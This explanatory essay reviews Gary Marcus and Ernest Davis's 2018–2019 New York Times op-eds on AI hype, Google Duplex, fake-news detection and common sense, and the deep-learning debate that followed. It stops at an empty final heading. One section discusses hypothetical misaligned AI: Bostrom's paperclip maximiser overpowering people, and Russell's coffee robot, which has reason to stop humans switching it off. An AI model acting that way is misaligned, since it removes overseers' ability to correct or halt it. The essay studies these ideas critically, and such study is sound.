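# Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's New York Times Op-Eds on Trustworthy AI, 2018–2019

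## What did Marcus and Davis say about AI hype in 2018?

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both of New York University, published three op-eds about artificial intelligence in The New York Times in 2018 and 2019. They argued that AI was oversold. The leading programs of the time picked up statistical patterns from data, and they thought people could not rely on such programs until the programs had common sense about time, space and causality. The first piece, "A.I. Is Harder Than You Think", appeared in May 2018. "No, A.I. Won't Solve the Fake News Problem" followed on 20 October 2018, and "How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust" on 6 September 2019, the month their book *Rebooting AI* came out.

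These dates come from Marcus and Davis's own lists, with one correction. *Bibliography for Rebooting AI* gives the October date, and Davis's *Writings for a general audience* gives the September one. Davis's list dates the first piece to May 2017, but that must be a slip, because the piece discusses a product that Google announced on 8 May 2018. His list also includes an earlier Times piece by the pair, from April 2014, on the problems of "big data".

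Marcus came to AI from studying how children learn language. His early research dealt with errors such as "goed" and "breaked". Children rarely hear adults use those words, so the errors suggest that a child has worked out a rule (add "-ed") and is applying it too widely. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that a mind cannot be one large undifferentiated neural network and must also have some machinery for manipulating symbols. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in December 2016. The company used deep learning, the method he is best known for criticising. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus, he called deep learning "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems", such as recognising syllables and objects, "but also not a panacea". His *Deep Learning* had set out ten concerns about the method in January 2018, and the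 op-eds presented part of that argument to general readers.

Davis received his doctorate from Yale in 1984 and has taught at New York University since 1983. Most of his research is on how to write everyday knowledge in a form that a computer can reason with. He published a textbook on the subject, *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*, in 1990, and later a 47-page journal article on how a box works. Marcus and Davis recalled in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (2025) that Marcus sought Davis out because of that work when he returned to AI after a long break.

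### Learned patterns and written rules

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made up of simple units connected by links, each with a numerical weight. During training, a procedure gives the network an example, such as a photograph of a cat, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If training goes well, after very many adjustments the network has learned patterns that also apply to photographs outside the training set, without anyone writing down what a cat looks like.

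Common sense is the everyday background knowledge about objects, people, time, space and causes that people use without being told it. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis and Marcus illustrated it with questions that sound silly, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Someone who reads that a pin was pulled out of a carrot and that "it had a hole" assumes that "it" is the carrot without considering the pin. The reader needs knowledge about pins and carrots to do this, because the grammar of the sentence isn't enough.

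Knowledge engineering is the attempt to write such knowledge down as explicit facts and rules. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, traced the idea to the earliest days of AI. In a simple case, a programmer enters that Lassie is a dog, that dogs are mammals and that mammals are furry, and the program infers that Lassie is furry. Rules can also have exceptions. If birds fly by default, the program infers that a robin flies, but a programmer can cancel the rule for penguins.

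Reasoning about time often comes down to a little algebra. Suppose a program knows that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died at a younger age. Write *b* for a year of birth and *d* for a year of death:

- Mozart was born earlier: *b*(Mozart) < *b*(Beethoven).
- Mozart died younger: *d*(Mozart) − *b*(Mozart) < *d*(Beethoven) − *b*(Beethoven).
- Adding the two lines gives *d*(Mozart) < *d*(Beethoven), so Mozart died first.

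Deduction from true premises guarantees a true conclusion, and a person can inspect every step, but a learned pattern offers no such guarantee. In June 2015 Davis and Marcus gave Google Translate the sentences "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". It correctly chose the German verb for labouring in the first and the verb for functioning in the second, because each noun often appears near that verb in German text. When they put a few words between the noun and the verb, writing of an electrician who had come to fix the telephone and of a telephone on a desk, Google Translate swapped the two verbs. Google had not yet moved the service to neural networks, so the example is evidence about statistical shortcuts in general more than about deep learning.

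The rule-writing approach has never scaled up to ordinary life. Marcus and Davis had acknowledged this in their 2015 article, writing that "nobody has yet come close to producing a satisfactory common-sense reasoner". Researchers had barely touched some areas of everyday knowledge, such as how people understand social institutions. Situations that look simple can also turn out to be very complicated to write out. Marcus and Davis gave the example of the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer, Woltz, finds his horse's severed head in his bed. To follow it, a viewer must grasp that Hagen, who arranged it, expected Woltz to realise who was responsible and to conclude that the same man could have him killed. Viewers do this in a second or two, but a program that worked from rules would need an account of what one person plans for another to believe about the first person's powers and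 intentions.

### The argument from a phone call

The first op-ed used a Google demonstration as its example. Earlier in 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. In May he presented Duplex, a program that phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment in a convincingly human voice. Nelson (2018), in *Day-to-day AI developments are underwhelming*, summarised Marcus and Davis's response on 19 May, and Big Medium's *AI Is Harder Than You Think* includes their central paragraphs. The account below relies on these two commentaries.

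Marcus and Davis argued that booking a haircut is a closed domain, a task narrow enough that its likely situations can be covered in advance. An American with a phrase book could make the same call in France or Germany, and nobody would conclude that the caller spoke the language. Doing well on such calls is therefore poor evidence of progress towards open conversation, in which the other person may bring up anything. They then compared the demonstration with the promises made for AI, including a revolution in medicine and household robots that people could trust. If the most capable AI company in the world could show nothing better than a reservation, they concluded, "it is time to reconsider that strategy".

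They wanted instead to return to knowledge engineering, whose aim they described as "to formalize, in a system of rules, the fundamental elements of human understanding". They hoped for help from cognitive psychologists, who study how human thought can be so flexible. They conceded that the original project was "difficult and unfinished" but argued that this did not make it misguided.

Google's engineers had openly stated the limits of Duplex before the op-ed appeared. In *Google Duplex*, the company's announcement, Leviathan and Matias (2018) wrote that one of their key insights was to "constrain Duplex to closed domains", and added, "It cannot carry out general conversations." Duplex used a speech recogniser to turn the other person's words into text. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence piece by piece and carries information forward, took in that text along with features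 of the audio, the history of the call and the details of the errand. The system used these to produce a reply, which a speech synthesiser read aloud with "hmm"s and "uh"s mixed in. Google trained the network on anonymised phone conversations, with a separate model of understanding for each task. When Google added a new domain, experienced operators supervised live calls and stepped in as needed until the system performed well enough to call alone.

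An example from Duplex's engineers shows why its narrow scope mattered. In a booking call, "Ok for 4" can mean four o'clock or four people. Those are more or less the only possibilities, and with enough recorded calls a network can learn which one fits the context. Outside booking calls, the range of things a remark might mean has no obvious limit, and no collection of calls will cover it. When Duplex detected a task it could not complete, such as an unusually complex appointment, it signalled to a human operator.

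Reporters saw this happen in June 2018, when Google took over a restaurant in New York and another in California for a day and let them act as staff. Pressman and Lashinsky (2018), in *Google’s Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations*, reported that Duplex mostly did well on requests such as "table for four". But when Lauren Goode of *Wired* asked whether the diners had allergies or needed a high chair, both ordinary questions for a restaurant, the call went to a person at Google. Scott Huffman, a Google vice president, said that "a lot can happen in a restaurant reservation conversation", and yet "not that many things". Google's executives also told the reporters that Duplex would not be an all-purpose assistant.

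Marcus and Davis were right on the narrow point that a demonstration is not evidence of general ability, and Google's engineers had said much the same. People who hear a fluent voice on the telephone tend to assume the speaker can do everything else a fluent speaker normally can, and that assumption failed for Duplex in the case of the high chair. Duplex's training procedure also supports their point. If each new domain needs another round of supervised calls, success with hair salons and restaurants does not amount to a general ability to converse, however many domains Google adds.

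The inference from Duplex to deep learning as a whole is much weaker. Google had deliberately restricted Duplex so that it would work reliably in calls to real businesses, so the product shows roughly what a company was prepared to release in 2018, not the limits of the method. To establish those limits, Marcus and Davis would have needed a reason why networks with more data, more computing power or a different design must fail in the same way, and they could not get one from a booking call. Within five years the public was holding open-ended conversations with programs that had learned from text. Marcus and Davis also treated the two approaches somewhat unevenly. They excused knowledge engineering, after decades of work, on the ground that an unfinished project may still be sound. A defender of deep learning could have made the same argument in 2018, with more working products to point to.

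The op-ed also seems to have been blunter than Marcus and Davis's considered view. Their 2015 survey of the field concluded that no single technique would be enough, and that progress would probably take new techniques and a better combination of existing ones. That position is more defensible than a return to the older programme, and Duplex provides no evidence against it.

### Could a program recognise fake news?

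The October op-ed responded to a forecast by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had testified before Congress earlier in 2018, when lawmakers were pressing the company about propaganda on its platform. *AI and Fake News* (2018), by the neurologist Steven Novella for The NESS, reports his prediction that AI able to filter out fake news would arrive in five to ten years. Marcus and Davis thought this too optimistic and answered that software could not yet come close to reliably telling real news from fake.

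Their reasons concern what it takes to judge a news story. According to Novella, they chose a challenging example, an article that used real facts to falsely suggest that one thing had caused another and left out important information such as the order of events. Checking each sentence against a store of known falsehoods would not expose a story like that, since every sentence may be true. A program would have to work out what the article implies, know when the events took place, notice which relevant facts were missing, and judge whether the supposed cause could have had the supposed effect.

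Marcus and Davis had reason to think that programs were far from this. Their 2015 survey had noted that software could not yet assign times to the events in a news story with high accuracy, and that is only a first step towards judging cause. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, Marcus had similarly distinguished searching from understanding. He said the right keywords could find almost any sentence on the web, but a system that could summarise an article in a way the reader trusts was still a long way off.

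Novella replied on 22 October that both sides had a point. He accepted that AI would not be able to detect subtle deception within five to ten years, but he doubted that Zuckerberg had promised this. He accused Marcus and Davis of a "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of rejecting a useful measure because it is imperfect. Much of what spread on Facebook was blatant fabrication, he argued, so software would do a lot of good if it only kept the crudest lies from spreading fast and earning money, and it could improve from there. He imagined programs removing the obvious cases, some form of crowdsourcing dealing with others, and human reviewers making the final decision where necessary. Facebook could remove a story, slow its spread, cut off its advertising income or attach a warning. He also pointed out that this would not introduce machine judgement for the first time, because algorithms were already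 choosing which news people saw.

The two positions are closer than they look, and they differ mainly over what "solve" means in the op-ed's title. If it means judging any story as a careful editor would, Novella conceded that Marcus and Davis were right. If it means reducing the harm, Marcus and Davis's example doesn't count against Zuckerberg, because a filter can miss the most artful story of the year and still stop thousands of crude ones. Facebook was already acting before the software was ready. Patheos' *The Secret Weapon in Facebook’s War Room* describes the room that the company opened to journalists that autumn, which employees from 20 teams staffed around the clock.

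Novella's prediction about how the contest would go was less well supported. He expected propagandists to learn to evade the filters but thought that dedicated programmers would stay ahead of them, as Google had done with people who tried to manipulate its search results. However, a search engine can often catch manipulation by its form, such as suspicious patterns of links, without deciding whether a page is true. A well-made false story may have the same form as an accurate one. In October 2019, *Machine learning can't flag false news, new studies show* (Uchill, 2019) reported MIT research that ran into this difficulty. The models were very good at recognising machine-written text, but they could not tell whether a story was true.

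## Why did they think trust requires common sense, and would common sense make AI safe?

Marcus and Davis (2019), in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, went further than they had the year before. In 2018 they had complained that companies promised too much. Now they argued that people already relied on AI systems that had not earned it, and that a different kind of machine could. The argument runs roughly like this:

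1. People rely more and more on AI systems, and those systems fail in serious ways.
2. They fail because they only detect statistical patterns in data and have almost no grasp of time, space or causality.
3. Getting better at detecting patterns will not give them that grasp.
4. A machine that has it can follow general instructions, including an instruction not to hurt people.
5. So researchers should build machines that grasp time, space and causality from the start. Until they do, society should greatly restrict what AI systems may do.

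Marcus and Davis listed three failures. Tesla cars driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had a history of crashing into stopped vehicles. Amazon's facial recognition system compared the faces of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs and reported 28 matches, all of them wrong. A program for vetting job applicants at Amazon systematically discriminated against women.

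### The cheese grater, the two Jeters and Washington's computer

To show what such systems lacked, Marcus and Davis described three small problems that people solve without effort. A young child who sees a cheese grater for the first time can work out why it has sharp-edged holes, where the cheese will fall through and which part to hold. AI systems of 2019 could label a grater correctly, they wrote, but none properly understood how an object's shape relates to its function. A label is enough for sorting photographs, but a kitchen robot also has to know what will happen if it presses down.

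Their second example was a photograph of the baseball player Derek Jeter. A deep-learning program can easily learn to tell pictures of Jeter from pictures of Siamese cats. But it does not know that a picture of two Jeters must be doctored because there is only one of him, while a picture of two Siamese cats is unremarkable because there are many. That inference depends on knowing that a person can be in only one place at a time. It also takes more knowledge than Marcus and Davis included, because an undoctored photograph can show Jeter twice if he is standing next to a poster of himself or in front of a mirror. A program that had only the one-place rule would classify that photograph as fake.

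They also typed "Did George Washington own a computer?" into Google. None of the first ten results gave the answer, and the top one was a news story about a computerised portrait of Martha Washington as a young woman. Talk to Books, a Google service that answered questions with passages from a huge collection of texts, returned 20 passages. Some were about Washington and some about the invention of computers, with nothing to connect the two. A person connects them with three pieces of knowledge:

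- Washington lived from 1732 to 1799.
- Electronic computers date from the 1940s.
- To own a thing, a person has to be alive at a time when the thing exists.

Any year in which Washington owned a computer would have to be both 1799 or earlier and 1940 or later. No such year exists, so he never owned one.

The question is clever because hardly anyone would bother to write down that Washington had no computer, so a program that looks for a matching passage will find nothing. For the same reason, we learn more from it about search tools than about deep learning. Google built both services to find existing text, so their failure leaves open whether a network could learn to compare two dates.

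### Writing down how a box works

Marcus and Davis had already tried to supply some of the missing knowledge by hand, in a 2017 project with Frazier-Logue on boxes, bottles, cups and bags. In *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, they wanted rules that would yield sound conclusions from very little information, as people do all the time. If you read that Wendy put her hand over a cup with a beetle in it and carried the cup outside, you know that the beetle went too. You don't need the cup's dimensions, and you could follow the story even if you thought a beetle was a small jellyfish.

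The simplest of their conclusions is that an object inside a rigid closed container stays there. A closed container completely surrounds the space inside it. Objects move continuously, so they can't vanish from one place and turn up in another. The object could therefore get out only by passing through the wall, which is impossible because two objects cannot occupy the same space. The proof holds for any object and any kind of motion, even if someone shakes the box. By contrast, a physics simulation of a half-full can of sand would need the shape and position of every grain to predict that the sand stays in the can.

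Davis and colleagues wanted the same rules to explain why the water in a tea kettle with its lid on can only come out of the spout. They imagined a cork in the spout. The kettle, lid and imaginary cork form a closed container, so anything that leaves must pass through where the cork would be.

All this took 78 definitions and 72 axioms, which are statements that a program accepts as true without proof. One of the five sample conclusions is that an agent who can reach into an open box can put a small object in it. The proof takes 300 steps, most of which show that the things the agent did not touch stayed as they were. The rules describe a world that has only one agent and where nothing ever breaks, and they allow an object to rest in mid-air.

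The work took about three person-months. Davis and colleagues estimated that a theory of 200,000 axioms would take 250 person-years at the same rate, though their count of about 150 axioms and definitions in three months implies closer to 330. They thought a project of that size was feasible and indispensable, but said it was "anybody's guess" what share of common sense it would cover.

A theorem prover, a program for logical deduction, verified the five conclusions, but finding a proof is much harder than checking one. According to *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (2022), which Davis co-wrote, nobody had yet implemented the theory in a program that reasons with it. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus nevertheless offered the theory as a model of the knowledge about space, time and causality that machines need. He added that a robot would need other machinery to connect such rules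 with what it perceives.

### Are the three concepts necessary, innate and sufficient?

The 2019 argument combines three claims, each of which needs its own support: reliable systems need concepts of time, space and causality; machines must have these concepts innately; and people can trust machines that have them.

Whether a reliable system needs common-sense concepts depends on its job. Marcus and Davis granted that pattern detection works fine for tagging photographs. A lift is reliable without any concepts. Their case is much stronger for a household robot or a car, which will encounter situations nobody planned for.

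Even so, a lack of common sense explains some of the failures they listed better than others. It explains the Autopilot example best, since a driver who understands that a parked lorry will still be there in three seconds will brake. But knowing that two objects cannot share a space doesn't help a car that has failed to detect the lorry. Common sense is less relevant to the face-matching example. Comparing 535 faces with 25,000 photographs means about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 wrong matches amount to one error in roughly 480,000. That is far too many if the police act on every match, but understanding causality is not much help in telling two similar faces apart. The obvious remedies are a stricter threshold for declaring a match and a person who checks the result.

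Biased hiring is probably not a failure of common sense. If a program learns from the past decisions of managers who preferred men, it will find a real pattern and repeat it. Causal knowledge would help somewhat, because a program that could separate what makes people good at a job from what merely went along with getting hired would be less likely to copy the managers. But the managers had plenty of common sense, including an understanding of time, space and causality, and they discriminated anyway. They lacked fairness, or the will to act on it, and giving a program axioms about objects would not supply either.

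Marcus and Davis gave less support for their demand that machines grasp the concepts "from the moment of their assembly". They observed that nobody has to teach people explicitly that an animal cannot be in two places at once. They were right, but people may still learn it by looking at things and handling them. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* recounts psychologists' finding that babies of two and a half months understand that an object cannot go into a closed container. Some of this knowledge may well be present at birth, but that does not settle how a machine should get it. Davis and colleagues had been more open-minded about this in 2017. Learning from the world, they wrote, "must ultimately be possible, since it is how children learn". They advised analysing what a machine needs to learn before applying general learning methods, which is much weaker than requiring it to know these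 things from the start.

Commonsense knowledge alone would not make a robot safe. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) centers on the distinction between having commonsense knowledge and exercising common sense. Someone who tells you to use a little common sense wants you to notice that something is out of the ordinary and act sensibly, not recall a fact. A robot might prove that water leaves a kettle by the spout and still scald someone because it never consulted that rule while pouring. Even if it consulted all its rules, it would still need some reason to avoid burning the person's hand.

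### Would a machine that understands harm avoid it?

Marcus and Davis expected conceptual understanding to remove worries about much more powerful machines as well. Their example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, in which a powerful AI told to make paperclips eventually turns the whole world into them, people included. They attributed this kind of speculation to extrapolating from the "mindless" systems of their day. They argued that a program that can only calculate correlations has no concept of harm, but that people can program one that knows about time, space and causality to obey the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbids a robot to injure people or to fail to act when they would come to harm. McLaughlin (2019) reported that they made the same claim in their book *Rebooting AI* that month.

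Marcus and Davis were partly right, because a rule against harm is no use to a machine that cannot tell what harms people. But common sense would make the machine safe only if it also followed the rule once it understood it. They described Bostrom's AI as one that "doesn't know when to stop", as if it were confused. To turn the world into paperclips, a machine has to make long plans, obtain materials and defeat the people who try to prevent it, all of which requires an excellent grasp of time, space and causality. Such a machine may know exactly what it is doing to people, but its goal gives it no reason to stop.

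Davis had earlier summarised the scenario more accurately in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). In that version, an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips would make them and then exhaust the resources of the universe checking that it had counted correctly.

Bostrom's scenario rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If this is true, knowledge does not by itself produce good motives, and someone has to build them in. Bostrom (2006) assigned that task to the designers in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a machine with a disastrous goal, but it does imply that we cannot conclude a machine will avoid harm just because it understands harm.

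Davis knew this argument and rejected it. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he called an understanding of present-day human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom had worried about an AI with a superhuman talent for manipulating people. Davis pointed out that such an AI would have to know what people consider moral, because somebody who comes across as amoral is a poor manipulator. He found it hard to see why getting an AI that understands morality to follow it would be technically difficult.

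Davis proposed that designers choose a set of admirable people who are dead, so that the AI cannot influence their opinions, and instruct the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He offered this as a minimal standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving us, and he admitted that it would need an AI with very powerful understanding. He also wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons, and an off switch inside every robot, where the robot could not reach it. He had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. These proposals are more cautious than the 2019 op-ed.

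Rob Bensinger replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published on 6 February 2015 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He mainly objected that an AI could come to understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. Davis's own example of a good confidence trickster supports this objection, since the trickster knows precisely what his victims think is right and uses it against them.

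Bensinger also saw a problem of timing. If the admirable person is Gandhi, programmers who write the rule before the AI is intelligent have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and they will probably get it wrong. If they wait until the AI is intelligent enough to work out what Gandhi would have wanted, they already need another reason to trust its answer. In the reply for MIRI, he called the use of dead people interesting and noted that Bostrom had endorsed a general version of it, but he suspected loopholes. He added that progress on ethics is harder to see than progress on vision, because people disagree more about the right answers and a machine with bad ethics is not necessarily less powerful.

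The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. The robot needs only a fixed goal and enough understanding of cause and effect to predict what the switch would do, not a survival instinct. If Russell is right, a better grasp of causality makes such a machine harder to control. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction.

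Bensinger and Russell had both raised this objection publicly before the op-ed appeared. Bensinger wrote more than four years earlier. Russell's book came out a month after the op-ed, in October 2019, but he had been using the coffee example in talks since at least 2017. Marcus and Davis didn't answer the objection, perhaps because an op-ed has so little room.

Davis has part of an answer. People teach one another morality by pointing to admirable examples, and an instruction that does this spares programmers from defining right and wrong. Designers trying to make a machine safe would be foolish not to use its understanding of people. But Davis treated as a detail the part that Bensinger considered most of the problem, and did not explain how designers would get the machine to actually aim at what the instruction says, or how they would find out that they had failed.

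### Misalignment in 2026, and Marcus's later views

The worry remained in 2026, although AI systems had become far more capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devoted a section of its August 2026 risk report to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October METR, which evaluates AI models, published an outside review of that section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and used only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

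Marcus and Davis expected machines to become less frightening as they understood more. Claude's developer still reports on misalignment, but this does not refute them, since they could fairly reply that nobody had built Claude the way they proposed. Still, the company evidently thinks a model's aims should be checked separately, as Bensinger's argument would recommend.

Marcus now describes alignment, getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, as a serious unsolved problem. In December 2025 he said that nobody can really align large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. He said that they do, or at least could, harm humans even when told not to. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes his demand for "a much stronger solution to the alignment problem". He has kept the diagnosis of 2019, noting that these models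 lack world models, which are internal representations of how the world works.

Marcus's views on policy have changed more visibly. In 2019 he treated restricting AI as the unattractive alternative to building it properly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban as too broad and complained that the bill neglected present harms. But he thought a temporary pause might be necessary, possibly for several years, and he repeated his call for an AI agency. He also endorsed a proposal by Anthony Aguirre under which developers could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

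Later that month, on the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Marcus argued that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, 2026, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*). In October he warned that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

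In these statements, Marcus doesn't withdraw what he and Davis wrote about paperclips and Asimov, but the statements are hard to reconcile with it. If a rich understanding of the world were enough to make a machine safe, the most intelligent systems would need the least proof of alignment, but the proposal Marcus endorsed requires the most proof for them. It is unclear whether Davis has changed his mind since.

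## How did machine-learning researchers respond?

Machine-learning researchers said little in public about the op-eds. No letter to the editor or detailed reply from a researcher seems to survive. Novella, who answered the piece on fake news, is a neurologist, and Nelson mainly summarised the first op-ed for readers of an electronics magazine. Facebook did become more cautious in its promises about fake news. By May 2019 its technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, had stopped promising significant progress in the near term, as Marcus noted in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (2019), an article for The Gradient. There is no sign that the op-ed on fake news contributed to this change.

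Researchers argued at much greater length, mostly on Twitter, about Marcus's wider critique of deep learning, in a debate that began four months before the first op-ed.

### Ten limits and a network that could not copy 15

Marcus published his ten concerns about deep learning on 2 January 2018, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that deep learning needs too much data, works poorly when situations change, has no natural way to represent nested structures such as a clause within a clause, and is poor at inferring what a text leaves unsaid. He also argued that it is hard to inspect and to combine with existing knowledge, does not separate causes from correlations, relies on the world staying stable, is easy to fool, and is hard to build dependable systems with.

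Much of his evidence came from experiments in which researchers changed a task slightly. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. When researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or added a wall in the middle of the screen, a program that had learned the game failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted irrelevant sentences into passages given to 16 question-answering models, and the models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

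Marcus traced many of these failures to a problem he had studied in 1997. He trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. The networks learned to copy those and some even numbers they had not seen, but when he gave them 15 (1111), they returned 14 (1110). The unit responsible for the last digit had never had to produce a 1, and it gained nothing from what the network had learned about copying the other digits. A person sees the rule at once and applies it to odd numbers too.

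The result depends on how the network is built. A convolutional network, the design that Yann LeCun pioneered for images, uses the same weights at every position, so it can recognise in one corner of a picture what it learned in another. A convolutional network trained to copy digits could copy the last digit correctly. Marcus accepted that convolution solves this class of problem but said it was not a general solution. His experiment shows that some networks fail to learn a simple rule, but it doesn't establish how many such failures better designs could fix.

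### Did he confuse deep learning with supervised learning?

Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, answered within two days. In his first tweet, reproduced in The Next Web's *That’s not how any of this works*, he called the article disappointing and complained that it barely mentioned achievements such as machine translation. He continued for at least ten tweets, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). He pointed out that a translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then generates the translation, and that this worked better than anything older, rule-based AI had produced.

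Dietterich mainly argued that deep learning is "a new style of programming", which he called differentiable programming. The programmer assembles a system from parts whose output changes smoothly when their internal numbers change, so a training algorithm can calculate how to adjust each number to reduce the error. Convolution and memory units are two such parts, and researchers were still discovering more. If Dietterich was right, the networks of 2017 were early programs in this style, and someone might fix their failures by adding a new part.

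Marcus had partly anticipated this in his paper, which praised networks with added memory as tentative steps towards combining deep learning with symbols. Dietterich pointed to much the same systems as examples of deep learning growing, while Marcus thought they drew on the rival symbolic approach. When Dietterich argued later in 2018 that nobody knew the limits of deep learning, Marcus conceded in Nautilus that nobody had formally proved any, but he thought the repeated failures in reasoning and language were strong evidence of them.

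LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have labelled with the right answers. A network can also learn without labels, for instance by predicting the next frame of a video and comparing its prediction with the actual frame.

Marcus had distinguished between the two. His paper has a section on unsupervised learning that describes this idea, credits LeCun with advocating it and calls it useful. But he expected such systems to still need a lot of data, and he did not see them as progress towards open-ended inference. LeCun had still found a weakness in Marcus's argument. Marcus's evidence came mostly from networks that had learned from labels or game scores, and he said little about why other networks should have the same limits.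 Later large language models learned first by predicting unlabelled text.

LeCun also said that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. That remark is more about Marcus's standing than his argument. The paper's recommendations included studying how children set themselves problems, building hybrid systems, and using harder tests, such as asking a program open-ended questions about any video, but none of them was a method an engineer could use.

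### "Nobody is pretending"

Later in 2018 Marcus tweeted that people should "stop pretending that the problem of object recognition is solved", adding the hashtag #AIisHarderThanYouThink, which he took from the title of the first op-ed. Because of that hashtag, the exchange that followed comes closest to a reply to the op-eds. LeCun answered sarcastically that Facebook had a huge team "pretending" to work on image recognition, and that 6,500 people had "pretended" to attend that year's big computer-vision conference. Another critic asked Marcus to name one researcher who had claimed the problem was solved.

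Marcus gave a longer answer in The Gradient the following year. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years. Marcus wrote that, as of late 2019, no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning. Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu, had written in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either then or soon.

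These quotations show that eminent researchers overpromised, which was the complaint in the op-eds. They do not meet the critic's challenge, because neither man said object recognition was solved. They also do not show that anyone believed deep learning alone would produce general intelligence, the notion Marcus said he hated. Ng's rule excludes anything that takes longer than a second. Some of Marcus's evidence was also second-hand. He took Hinton's forecasts about conversation and logic from a paraphrase in The Guardian. After LeCun objected to a paragraph based on a 2015 report in Wired, Marcus looked into it, decided the headline might have misrepresented LeCun, and removed the paragraph.

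### Symbols and the missing alternative

The next quarrel began in November 2018, after Yoshua Bengio, another of the best-known pioneers, told an interviewer that deep learning had to be extended to reasoning and causality. Marcus tweeted that he had been saying this since 2012. According to Marcus's account in Nautilus, LeCun replied that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms.

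The quarrel was about symbols. A symbol stands for something, and a rule can operate on it whatever it stands for. The equation *y* = *x* + 2 works for any value of *x*, including numbers nobody has tried. A network trained only on examples may approximate the rule near those examples but fail further away, as with 15. Marcus had long argued that minds need such rules, and he also pointed out that nearly all software runs on them.

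LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had written in a 2015 review for Nature that the field needed to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors (long lists of numbers). In the same passage, they said major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. So both sides wanted machines that reason, but they disagreed about whether that reasoning should use symbols. In a talk that year, Hinton compared belief in symbolic reasoning to the old belief that light needs an "aether" to travel through.

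In one exchange LeCun told Marcus to stop "making a career of criticizing" deep learning without proposing practical alternatives. He then granted that people may criticise without an alternative, but said they cannot take credit for a solution unless they propose one. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher whom Marcus had thanked for comments on his paper, made a similar complaint, though he agreed with much of the critique and had published criticism of the field himself. He objected to Marcus's claim to have been first, because Judea Pearl had argued the point earlier and more rigorously. He also objected to what he saw as attacks on people for failing to solve problems that Marcus had not solved either.

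Whether a network can copy an odd number doesn't depend on whether Marcus writes algorithms. His lack of an alternative matters more, because he also wanted the field to change direction and needed some reason to think another direction would work better. In early 2019 he admitted in Synced's *AI Hasn’t Found Its Isaac Newton*, "I don’t think that what I want exists in AI yet."

A year later Marcus had a fuller answer. He listed hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols or rules, that were already working:

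- Google Search used neural networks together with a large database of facts stored as symbols.
- AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, used networks to judge positions and a search through possible moves to choose among them. The networks alone played worse.
- OpenAI's robot hand learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube by deep learning, but an algorithm from 1992 worked out which faces to turn.

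*A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports the reply to the last example, which was that the robot could also have learned to solve the puzzle with more training. The list shows that hybrids can be practical, but Go and the Rubik's cube are closed domains, unlike everyday life. Marcus himself said that Google Search was hardly the robust intelligence he had in mind.

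### How much can a network learn?

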